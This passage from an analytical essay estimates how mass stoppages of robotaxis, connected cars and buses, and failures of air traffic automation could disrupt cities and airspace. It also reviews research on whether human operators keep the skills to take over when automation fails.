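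Manhattan covers about 59 square kilometres, so 2,500 vehicles there would be 42 per square kilometre. Waymo has roughly 1.4 per square kilometre in its San Francisco area and 2.9 in Los Angeles. If all 1,200 of the San Francisco cars were inside the city limits, an area of about 120 square kilometres, there would be 10 per square kilometre. Even at 42 per square kilometre, most of the network survives. Manhattan probably has more than 1,000 kilometres of traffic lane, so 13 stopped vehicles per kilometre of lane would mean at least 13,000 on the island, or 220 per square kilometre. Waymo's national fleet is about a third of 13,000.

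In China, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock exchange filing, reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Its rival WeRide's filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports about 4,100 driverless vehicles at the end of October. More than 2,300 were robotaxis, about 600 of them in the Middle East.

Baidu doesn't disclose the size of its Apollo Go fleet, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), but the distance driven gives a rough estimate. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports about 34 million driverless kilometres in the third quarter, or about 370,000 a day. That would take about 1,850 cars if each covered 200 kilometres a day, about 3,700 at 100 kilometres, and about 1,200 at 300. Most of Apollo Go's business in Wuhan was still suspended or only partly restored after the stoppage in March, so the company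 may own many more cars than it was using.

These fleets are growing quickly. Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them with $5 billion of new debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo seems likely to miss that target, because it would have had to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year. It may therefore reach 20,000 later than planned too. Hyundai has said that it plans to build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo.

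If San Francisco kept its present share of about 30 per cent, a fleet of 20,000 would put 6,000 cars in and around the city. San Francisco proper would need about 5,000 to match the Manhattan model's 42 per square kilometre. A complete stoppage at the end of the decade, or somewhat earlier, might therefore reach the density at which whole neighbourhoods can close by chance. It would still be well short of the density needed to split the city into disconnected parts.

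Morgan Stanley has estimated that China's robotaxi fleet could reach 1 million in 2035, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. The Chinese companies' fleets now total perhaps 7,000 robotaxis, including some abroad. To reach 1 million in nine years, they would have to grow by about 73 per cent a year, and at that steady pace they would total some 60,000 at the end of 2030. The 2030 figure is only an interpolation, and the growth could easily come earlier or later. Investment banks' forecasts for driverless cars also deserve some suspicion, because many past predicted dates were missed.

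Suppose the forecast is right and one large city gets 50,000 of the million vehicles. Spread over 1,000 square kilometres, about the size of Pony AI's connected service area in Guangzhou, that is 50 per square kilometre, slightly above the lower of the two Manhattan levels and less than a quarter of the upper one. But if half of them are in the central 100 square kilometres at rush hour, the density there is 250 per square kilometre, and the centre could fragment. That would require all of them to stop at the same time. If five companies with separate systems share the market, a failure at one would stop far fewer vehicles.

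The number of driverless trucks is harder to predict, but each stopped truck blocks more road than a stopped car. Pony AI says its newest heavy truck has entered mass production and a driverless light truck is starting work with delivery companies in large Chinese cities. If a stopped truck takes up 20 metres and a passing car needs 7, s rises from 14 to 27 metres. With six stopped trucks per kilometre per lane, the chance that a one-kilometre road closes is 86 per cent for two lanes and 46 per cent for three. With the same number of stopped cars, it is 64 and 15 per cent. Trucks will do most of their driving on highways, which have more lanes and a shoulder, but they are much harder to tow.

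### Ordinary cars and buses with remote updates

A mass stoppage could also involve ordinary cars, because many manufacturers can send them new software over a mobile connection. Vivek and colleagues counted over 40 million internet-connected vehicles in the United States in 2019. Private cars spend most of their time parked, but if only one in twenty of these vehicles is on the road at a given moment, that is still 2 million, more than 400 times Waymo's current fleet.

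Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made around 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the Manhattan model, the city would have a more than 40 per cent chance of fragmenting if all of one maker's vehicles stopped during rush hour, and an over 95 per cent chance if all of two makers' vehicles stopped together.

That calculation overstated the danger in 2019, since many of those vehicles were too old to have a connection. A year later, Vivek estimated that 20 per cent of American vehicles were connected. At that share, one large manufacturer's connected vehicles would have made up only about 2 per cent of the traffic. Vivek and colleagues put the chance of fragmentation below 10 per cent even if 5 per cent of the traffic stopped. But the connected share is growing as people replace old cars with connected ones, and by the 2030s nearly all of a manufacturer's vehicles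 on the road may be connected.

A manufacturer also can't necessarily stop a car just because it is online, since some connections serve only maps and music. Buyers usually can't tell which kind of connection a vehicle has. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, is one of the few buyers that checked.

In August 2025, Ruter tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL, according to *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) from EMTA, the network of European transport authorities. The buses' cameras weren't connected to the internet, so outsiders couldn't use them for surveillance. But Yutong had remote access to its bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded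 that "in theory, this could be exploited to affect the bus", including by turning it off (Fortune, 2025).

Yutong disputes this. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company says remote control is technically impossible, and that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and only for comfort, displays and diagnostics. Ruter didn't find that anyone had stopped a bus or planned to. Ruter's view of what the access would allow probably deserves more weight than Yutong's, because Ruter examined the vehicle and doesn't sell buses. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) also reports, in Yutong's favour, that the systems were not concealed in the way one would expect of a hidden means of shutting the bus down, and that Ruter considered the bus easy to isolate from the outside.

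The VDL bus had no remote updates and therefore no such exposure. However, a mechanic has to visit every bus to install a fix, even for a dangerous fault. This is tolerable with a few dozen buses at one depot. A manufacturer with several million cars would take months to reach them all, and some owners would never bring theirs in.

About 850 Yutong buses run in Norway, according to an aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Oslo Probe Finds Remote Access on Chinese E-Buses, Triggering Fixes and Reviews*. Stopping them all would mainly harm passengers, because the buses are too few and too scattered to close a city's roads as stopped vehicles do in the model.

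### Sending updates in stages

Ruter kept remote updates but now delays and inspects them before they reach its buses. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* confirms that the operator can check an update before it takes effect. Ruter has also announced stricter security requirements for new buses.

Manufacturers can get a similar benefit by staggering updates, sending new software to a small group of vehicles first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update would leave 12 stopped vehicles per kilometre per lane if every vehicle received it at once. A two-lane road one kilometre long would then have a 98 per cent chance of being blocked. If the update goes to a tenth of the vehicles first and the company notices the fault in time, the density falls to 1.2 and the chance to 4 per cent. The chance falls more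 than tenfold because it takes a pair of stopped vehicles to block both lanes, and a tenth as many vehicles form only a hundredth as many possible blocking pairs.

Staggering updates helps only if the pause between groups of vehicles is longer than the time a fault takes to appear. A fault that stops cars within minutes of installation is easy to catch, but one that appears only in freezing weather or on a particular date may reach every vehicle before anyone notices it. Staggering also doesn't help if a central service the cars depend on fails, as may have happened in Wuhan, since no update is involved.

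Installing updates while the car is parked also helps, and is common practice for private cars. If a faulty update keeps the car from starting, the owner is inconvenienced but the car doesn't block a lane. Robotaxis spend more of the day on the road, but their operators can update them when they return to depots to charge.

A staggered schedule limits an attacker only if something outside the manufacturer's update system enforces it, because someone who controls that system could send the software to every vehicle at once. A delay built into the vehicle, or one imposed by a fleet owner such as Ruter, would still apply, much like the random delay in British car chargers. Such delays also hold back urgent security fixes, so a company that staggers updates over a month leaves some of its cars exposed to a known weakness for a month.

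Vivek and colleagues propose dividing a city's connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each connecting 5 per cent of the cars, the loss of any one would have a less than 10 per cent chance of fragmenting Manhattan. An attacker would have to break into several networks to do more damage. The idea is sound if the networks really are separate, but 20 brands that buy their update service from the same supplier would count as one network.

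### Vehicles that keep moving

All of this assumes that the vehicles stop. Vehicles that kept moving dangerously would do most of their harm in the first seconds or minutes, before tow trucks, cleared routes or remote staff could prevent it. Far fewer vehicles would also be needed to cause serious harm, because a single moving heavy truck can kill people, while a single stopped one usually causes a queue.

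The defences therefore have to be on board. In most ordinary cars the brake pedal is still physically connected to the brakes, so the driver can brake whatever the software does. This helps less if the car has been driving itself and suddenly hands control to someone who wasn't paying attention, a danger that Vivek and colleagues mention. A driverless vehicle needs a substitute, such as a second computer with its own power supply that can brake when the main one behaves strangely. Fixed limits on speed and sharp steering reduce the harm further. Halving a vehicle's speed cuts the energy it carries into a collision to a quarter.

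Designers can also separate the parts that connect to the internet from the parts that steer and brake, and make the vehicle reject software without a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. A signature does not protect against the manufacturer's own mistakes or an attacker who has taken over its signing system. The emergency braking computer should therefore not accept changes through the same remote update as the main computer, because a single faulty or malicious update could then disable both.

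These safeguards mostly work by stopping the vehicle, which reduces collisions but makes a blocked road more likely. Vivek and colleagues describe the same trade-off for security software that puts a car into a "safe mode" when it detects tampering. The trade-off is clearly worthwhile for one car. It is still worthwhile for a large fleet, but the company then needs a way to clear many stopped vehicles from the road. Vehicles designed to brake gently and head for the kerb are also much better for the city than ones that halt in their lane.

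## Air traffic: staying safe by flying less

When an air traffic system fails, managers cut traffic to what people can handle with the equipment that still works, so the harm is mostly delay. Premise 1, that fallbacks limit the damage today, therefore has stronger support here than in power grids or robotaxi fleets. However, cutting departures does much less for aircraft already in the air, and automation could allow more aircraft to fly at once than people can manage.

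### From the departure gate to the cockpit

Holding aircraft at the gate is the cheapest protection, and it works when staff are short as well as when equipment fails. During the US government shutdown of November 2025, controllers were working without pay and pilots were reporting strain on the system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025), which runs the country's air traffic control, announced a temporary 10 per cent cut in flights at 40 busy airports.

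Aircraft already flying need more room when controllers can see less. On high-altitude routes with radar, American controllers normally keep aircraft at the same height at least five nautical miles apart. Without radar, they have to work from pilots' position reports and might leave ten minutes between aircraft on the same track. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 80 nautical miles in that time, so each height on the route has room for a sixteenth as many aircraft.

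Controllers send some routine instructions as text messages and go back to voice radio if the link fails. If the radio also fails, pilots follow published rules, which broadly require them to keep to their existing route and heights so that controllers can predict where they will go and keep other aircraft clear. Neighbouring centres can also take over part of the airspace of a centre that fails, as they did in September 2014 after a contractor set fire to the centre near Chicago and put it out of action for more than two weeks.

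Thin traffic makes collisions much less likely, but it isn't enough by itself to prevent them. Airliners also carry collision-warning equipment that exchanges signals directly with nearby aircraft. If two get too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually well under a minute before they would meet. Two aircraft with this equipment still collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, when there was very little traffic. One crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend, although their equipment was telling them to climb, and the other crew descended as their equipment instructed. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The controller was working alone at night with some of his systems down for maintenance.

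Two pilots back up all this equipment. One can fly while the other handles the radio, navigation and checklists, and in decent weather they can land with little help from the ground.

### Britain, 28 August 2023

On a public holiday in August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year, the system that processes British flight plans shut itself down. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

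The airline had filed a valid flight plan. Software at NATS, the company that runs en-route control in Britain, searched it for the point where the flight would leave British airspace and selected the code DVL. That code stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and the original plan used it for Devil's Lake. The flight therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before it entered. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to avoid passing errors to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, all within about 20 seconds.

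The system typically processed 800 flight plans in a busy hour, but staff typing at seven terminals could manage only about 60. Controllers still had information at first, because their displays drew on stored flight data covering the next four hours. But that data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height, so the staff spent most of their typing time on aircraft already in the air and left new flights waiting.

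The failure began at about 08:30. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, to 60 from 12:20 and to 30 from 13:00. It began easing the limits at 15:24, after engineers had repaired the system, and lifted the last of them at 18:03.

Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who were delayed by more than three hours. Seven hours of restrictions left aircraft and crews in the wrong places, and airlines needed until the following weekend to complete the last re-routed journeys. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Some passengers suffered far more than others. One disabled passenger waited two extra days in Portugal, got home in considerable pain and took four more days to return to her normal level of medication.

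NATS estimated that entering flight data by hand to replace 80 per cent of the system's capacity would take about 200 extra staff through the seven busiest months, cost £10.75 million a year and introduce more errors. The panel agreed that this wasn't justified. On cost alone, the case against the extra staff is weaker than it sounds. If they could prevent the whole loss, they would pay for themselves with one such failure every seven to nine years, and NATS's previous major outage was in December 2014. But they would help only when this particular system failed, and typing errors in flight data are a safety risk, whereas delay mostly is not.

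Faster repair looks more worthwhile. The manufacturer's engineers estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes of hearing from NATS, but NATS didn't call them for more than four hours. If it had called after one hour, they might have fixed the fault before any restrictions began, though the manufacturer said earlier work by NATS's own engineers had helped it rule out several causes.

People did only 7.5 per cent of the software's job by hand, and the flow managers reduced traffic to match.

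### The United States, 13 November 2026

The American failure three years later was a harder test because it affected radar and radio as well as paperwork. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* reports that the trouble began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time and that the FAA stopped departures across the country at about 3:54. Britain had been able to wait two and a half hours before restricting flights because it had stored data. The FAA couldn't wait that long, since controllers can't keep aircraft apart with a two-hour-old radar picture.

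The trouble started with a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). FAA head Bryan Bedford blamed a bad installation combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Both explanations could be right. On 2 December, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation.

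Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude traffic had intermittent problems on both primary and backup lines. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time. Controllers and pilots brought them down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. By 7:05 that evening, 670 flights had returned to where they started and 157 had diverted to other airports. Departures resumed at 8:15.

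Airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights in three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), which cites Reuters. The ground stop did not cause all of these cancellations. On the Sunday, airlines still cancelled about 5 per cent of flights, compared with the usual 3.4 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026).

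The 3,500 safe landings are good evidence that the current fallback works, but weaker evidence about how it would work in a more automated future. Part of the radar and radio coverage survived the failure, though not by design. The traffic was also at a level that controllers handle every day, because they were already keeping aircraft apart themselves before the fault.

### What SMART does

Some people suspected the FAA's new AI tool of causing the ground stop. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection the same day, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The later explanations about routers support its denial.

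The tool is called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the June contract announcement, describes software that compares airline schedules with weather and airport capacity, predicts where too many flights will converge, and proposes changes to routes and timings before departure. The 12-year contract is worth about $875 million and also covers new flow-management software for the FAA's national command centre. SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including how many controllers each facility has on duty. According to Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, it uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI.

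The FAA began using SMART in a limited way on 21 September 2026, around the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November it announced an extension to all 22 regional centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington review the software's proposals and forward suggestions to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities, where managers accept or reject them. On the scale of authority used for grid software, SMART only recommends. It is used to manage traffic flows, and controllers are still entirely responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

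The FAA argues that its staff can foresee thousands of scheduling conflicts every day but let them turn into delays because they lack a better way to prevent them. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that "the machine never makes a decision", KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports. He also said that traffic managers have better predictive software in their phones' map apps than at work. The big airlines support the project.

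The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has taken no position on the tool's quality. It said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. It is odd to leave the union out of a project that is supposed to make its members' work easier. Dave Riley, a retired controller, calls SMART a step in the right direction but doubts that it will do much about the shortage of controllers.

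Don Beyer, who represents the Virginia district that includes Reagan National Airport, objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs". On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the system until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The nationwide extension came 50 days after the launch. Officials said they had tested the system in phases and trained staff first, but AVweb notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions.

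The early results are largely inconclusive. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and a total saving of 30 hours of flying time. So far the tool seems to have had little effect, harmful or otherwise. A count of the recommendations that local managers turned down, with their reasons, would be more useful than these figures.

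Beyer's worry that lives are at risk seems overstated for the present version of SMART. If SMART gives bad advice and three groups of people miss it, too many aircraft may head for the same airspace, and controllers will hold or turn them as they do during storms. If SMART fails completely, the FAA still has the older systems that SMART works alongside.

Over time the tool could still affect the damage limit, because the FAA also wants it to increase capacity. If it spreads flights into empty airspace, no controller has to handle more aircraft than before. But if the FAA responds to smoother traffic by allowing more aircraft into each sector, the block of airspace that one team controls, the margin that protected those 3,500 flights will shrink, even if the software never instructs an aircraft. A rise in the number of aircraft the FAA allows in a sector at once would show that this is happening.

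### Software that separates aircraft

Europe has longer-range plans to give automation more authority. The European ATM Master Plan, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic management (ATM), rates automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2, software supports decisions and proposes solutions. At level 3, it starts some actions itself under a controller's supervision. At level 4, it decides and acts on its own within set limits and calls in a person when a situation goes beyond them. This is direct control in the sense used for grids. At level 5, no person is needed. In the plan's 2025 edition, level 4 is part of the vision for 2045, while the targets for 2035 are mostly about better support for controllers.

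Such dates tend to slip. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel noted that Britain's replacement for its ageing flight-data systems, once due in the 2000s and then in 2015, is now due in 2030. The delay came from building and introducing a complex system, which better AI models don't obviously speed up. Given this record, level 4 is unlikely to be routine in busy European airspace before the 2040s, though it might arrive sooner in quieter airspace.

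Researchers are already working on AI that can keep aircraft separated. In Project Bluebird, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have built a detailed simulation of British airspace in which AI agents direct traffic, and have tested agents on exercises like those given to trainee controllers. The intended next step is a shadow trial, in which the software makes decisions from live traffic data but nobody passes them to pilots. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it can't show what happens when the software stops, because a person is already in control.

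Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, has been developing a tool that is eventually meant to handle simple traffic by itself at quiet times. Quiet times are the right place to begin because if the software fails with six aircraft in the sector, a controller can take all of them back. The economic reward, however, is in automating busy times.

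### Thirty aircraft where people can handle fifteen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft in a sector, automation allows 30, and the automation fails when 30 are present.

The controller's task is then more than twice as hard, because any two aircraft might come into conflict, and 15 aircraft form 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 pairs, while 30 form 435. Radio also limits the controller, since only one person can usefully speak on a frequency at a time. If each exchange takes ten seconds, the controller needs five minutes to speak to all 30 aircraft, and in that time an airliner at 480 knots flies 40 nautical miles.

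Suppose also that each aircraft takes 20 minutes to cross the sector, so that 1.5 enter and 1.5 leave every minute. Managers stop all departures the moment the automation fails. Flights that took off earlier are still on their way, and if they normally reach this sector anything from zero to 120 minutes after take-off, in equal proportions, the arrivals dwindle to nothing over two hours. From 20 minutes after the stop, the number of aircraft in the sector is

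N = 30 × [1 − (t − 10) ÷ 120]

where t is the number of minutes since departures stopped. After 20 minutes there are still 27 or 28. The number falls to 15 only after 70 minutes, so for more than an hour the controller has more aircraft than anyone can safely handle, although the flow managers did exactly the right thing at once. The British review makes the same point about real traffic: departure slots can't hold back aircraft that have already left. Nor do the European slots apply to flights from distant airports, such as those crossing the Atlantic.

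Stopping the flow of aircraft from neighbouring sectors helps far more. The 30 aircraft then leave at 1.5 a minute, so 15 remain after ten minutes. But the neighbouring sectors have to hold or turn back 15 aircraft in that time. If they use the same software and it has failed there too, each has 30 aircraft of its own and no room for more.

The simplest safeguard is never to allow more than 15 aircraft in the sector, but this gives up the extra capacity that was the reason for buying the automation. A limit of 20 is a compromise. From there, the sector would take five minutes to get back to 15 with its neighbours' help and 40 minutes without it.

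As another safeguard, the software could keep giving each aircraft a path that stays clear of all the others for the next 20 minutes, and the aircraft could store it on board. If the software failed, all the aircraft in the sector could follow their stored paths out while neighbouring sectors stopped sending more in. The paths would back up separation as Britain's four hours of stored data backs up flight plans. A thunderstorm could make some of the paths unusable, but a controller could guide three aircraft to safety much more easily than 30.

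A second automated system could take over if it ran different software and did nothing except keep aircraft apart, even if inefficiently. NATS already uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It didn't do this for its flight plan system, mainly because of the cost of developing and approving two versions. That cost seems unavoidable if automation is to separate twice as many aircraft as human controllers could handle.

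Spare controllers could also split the sector in two and take 15 aircraft each, if they were on duty, knew the traffic and had a second radio frequency. American controllers already work compulsory overtime, so this would be hard to arrange. Aircraft would still carry collision-warning equipment, but it was designed for the occasional pair that controllers fail to keep apart, and it would be reckless to plan on using it for an hour in crowded airspace.

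### One pilot at the controls

Failures on the ground also do less harm because each airliner has two pilots. Manufacturers have explored two ways of using fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the airliner carries only one pilot.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise and flights with only one pilot aboard, and published the findings in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, having one pilot at the controls during the cruise could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two. They were concerned about a pilot falling ill or asleep unnoticed, mistakes that a colleague would have caught, grogginess after waking, and toilet breaks. On a flight with only one pilot aboard, all of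 these problems last longer. EASA turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which could first be proven on flights with two pilots.

The finding concerns present cockpits, so it doesn't rule out smaller crews in the 2030s. An aircraft that could detect an unconscious pilot and land itself would address part of the problem. Some small aircraft already have automatic emergency landing, where a passenger can press a button and the system chooses an airport and lands. But the system depends on a working air traffic control service to keep other aircraft out of the way.

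Smaller crews would matter most in a failure like the one of 13 November. A crew that suddenly has to divert must fly the plane, talk to a controller on a crowded frequency, work out the fuel and check the weather at another airport. If one pilot is asleep, the other has to do all of this at first. The second pilot might add very little on an ordinary night, so records from ordinary flights could make a reduced crew look safer than it is.

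### The beacons the FAA keeps

The fallbacks described so far mostly grew out of the way aviation already worked, but the FAA is deliberately keeping some of its older VORs, ground beacons from which a pilot can work out a direction, as a fallback for satellite navigation. Most aircraft now navigate by satellite, usually with GPS, and the agency has been switching off many of the beacons. Under a plan for a "minimum operational network", it is reducing their number from nearly 900 to about 590 by 2030.

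The FAA chose which beacons to keep so that, if GPS fails, an aircraft flying at least 5,000 feet above the ground almost anywhere in the contiguous United States should be able to receive one. The aircraft should also be able to find an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land in poor weather without GPS. A light aircraft flying at a typical speed of 150 knots would cover that distance in 40 minutes. The network matters most for smaller aircraft, because many airliners can also navigate with other ground transmitters or with instruments that track their own movement.

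In 2011 the FAA put the cost of running its 967 beacons at more than $110 million a year, or about $114,000 each, and the cost of replacing them all at over $1 billion. At that running cost, keeping 590 as a national fallback for navigation would cost around $67 million a year in 2011 prices. That is roughly as much as the contract for SMART, a new piece of scheduling software, which averages about $73 million a year. Inflation and ageing parts have presumably raised the real cost of the beacons since 2011.

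The threat from jamming and false signals is real enough to justify flying less. A September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office found gaps in how the FAA manages them, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

The network is meant to get aircraft down safely, but it would not keep the airlines on schedule, because with fewer beacons and less direct routes the FAA would still have to hold departures. It works only if the aircraft has a VOR receiver and the pilot remembers how to use it. It also doesn't provide positions for controllers' displays, which now rely heavily on those that aircraft calculate from satellite signals and broadcast, so the FAA has to keep some of its radars running as well.

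## Whether operators can still take over

Premise 3 is that the fallbacks will shrink, which can happen through lost skill as well as scrapped equipment. Pilots can fall back on radio beacons only if they can still navigate by them, and crews can fall back on hand-operated switches only if they know which ones to throw. A company knows when it has scrapped equipment, but people can lose an ability without noticing, and their employer may find out only when the automation fails.

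### Four requirements

To take over, operators need enough people on duty, knowledge of the current situation, practised skill and time to act. Having plenty of one seldom makes up for lacking another. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had too few remote staff. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators were at their desks but didn't know their alarms had stopped working. In April 2025, Spain's operators knew how to connect a reactor but ran out of time.

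A person can be formally in charge when only the first requirement is met, and a company could truthfully tell a regulator that a qualified person was in control. For example, a certified grid operator on a night shift in 2033 might have full authority to overrule the dispatch software, which has adjusted power plants for nine hours without requiring any input. The software then stops when an overloaded line is four minutes from disconnecting. The operator doesn't know why the plants are running at their present output and would need ten minutes to work out a redispatch by hand, having last done so eight months ago in a simulator.

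### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of how people end up in this position is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Routine work is automated first, so operators lose the practice it gave them, and the work left to them is rare and difficult. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but will probably be neither.

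Bainbridge's examples came mostly from industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She reported a worry that automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

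Operators need time to build awareness of what a process is doing. Those who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Watching a screen is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

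Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection against failures that unfold within seconds. She thought nobody should build a plant if such protection was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The power grid needs this kind of protection, because relays have to stop a falling frequency before anyone can react. Her argument about operators taking over applies to the slower work of diagnosis and recovery.

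Flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, which is a fair reason not to read her too gloomily. But automation can prevent many small accidents and still leave people less able to deal with a rare large one, and the rare large accidents determine the limit on damage.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had trained extensively in flying by hand. But only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off.

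The pilots could still control the aircraft. When they arrived at an airport without either aid, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 attempts. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in seven of 48 attempts, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots found navigating much harder. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them use VOR beacons, the kind the FAA is keeping in case GPS fails. None of the 16 practised this. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot avoided all such errors. They could work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next, which is discouraging for anyone counting on the beacons.

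The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced faults. When the airspeed readings became false, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 15 kept following the readings until the stall warning went off. Eight of them set it off at least four times.

During the navigation tests, pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the computer and 5 per cent without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This could mean that pilots keep their skill by following what the automation does, but weaker pilots may also be more easily distracted. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before their years with automation, so the experiment can't show whether the weaker ones had lost skill or had never been very good.

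A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues summarise, came closer to measuring the loss of skill directly. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control had held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and keeping track of position.

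### More automation and worse recovery

Researchers who pooled 18 experiments in 2014 found a similar trade-off in other tasks. Each experiment compared weaker and stronger automation, mostly with students. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance when people had to resume the task after a failure (−0.34, from nine of the experiments).

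The loss was greatest where software went from interpreting information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. That figure comes from only two of the experiments, so it deserves much less confidence than its size suggests. On the scale of authority used earlier for grid software, the boundary between interpreting and choosing lies just below recommendation, so advisory systems are already past it. If the result holds for control rooms, it undermines the assumption that people stay in practice as long as they approve every action.

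Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they think such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. This doesn't necessarily support optimism about operators taking over. Professionals know their systems and work in teams, which should help them recover, but much more can go wrong on a grid than in a student experiment.

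Research on driving is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found a workload similar to that of ordinary driving.

### Doctors who use AI

The most direct evidence on modern AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of the procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in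 22.4 per cent of patients examined without it in the three months afterwards.

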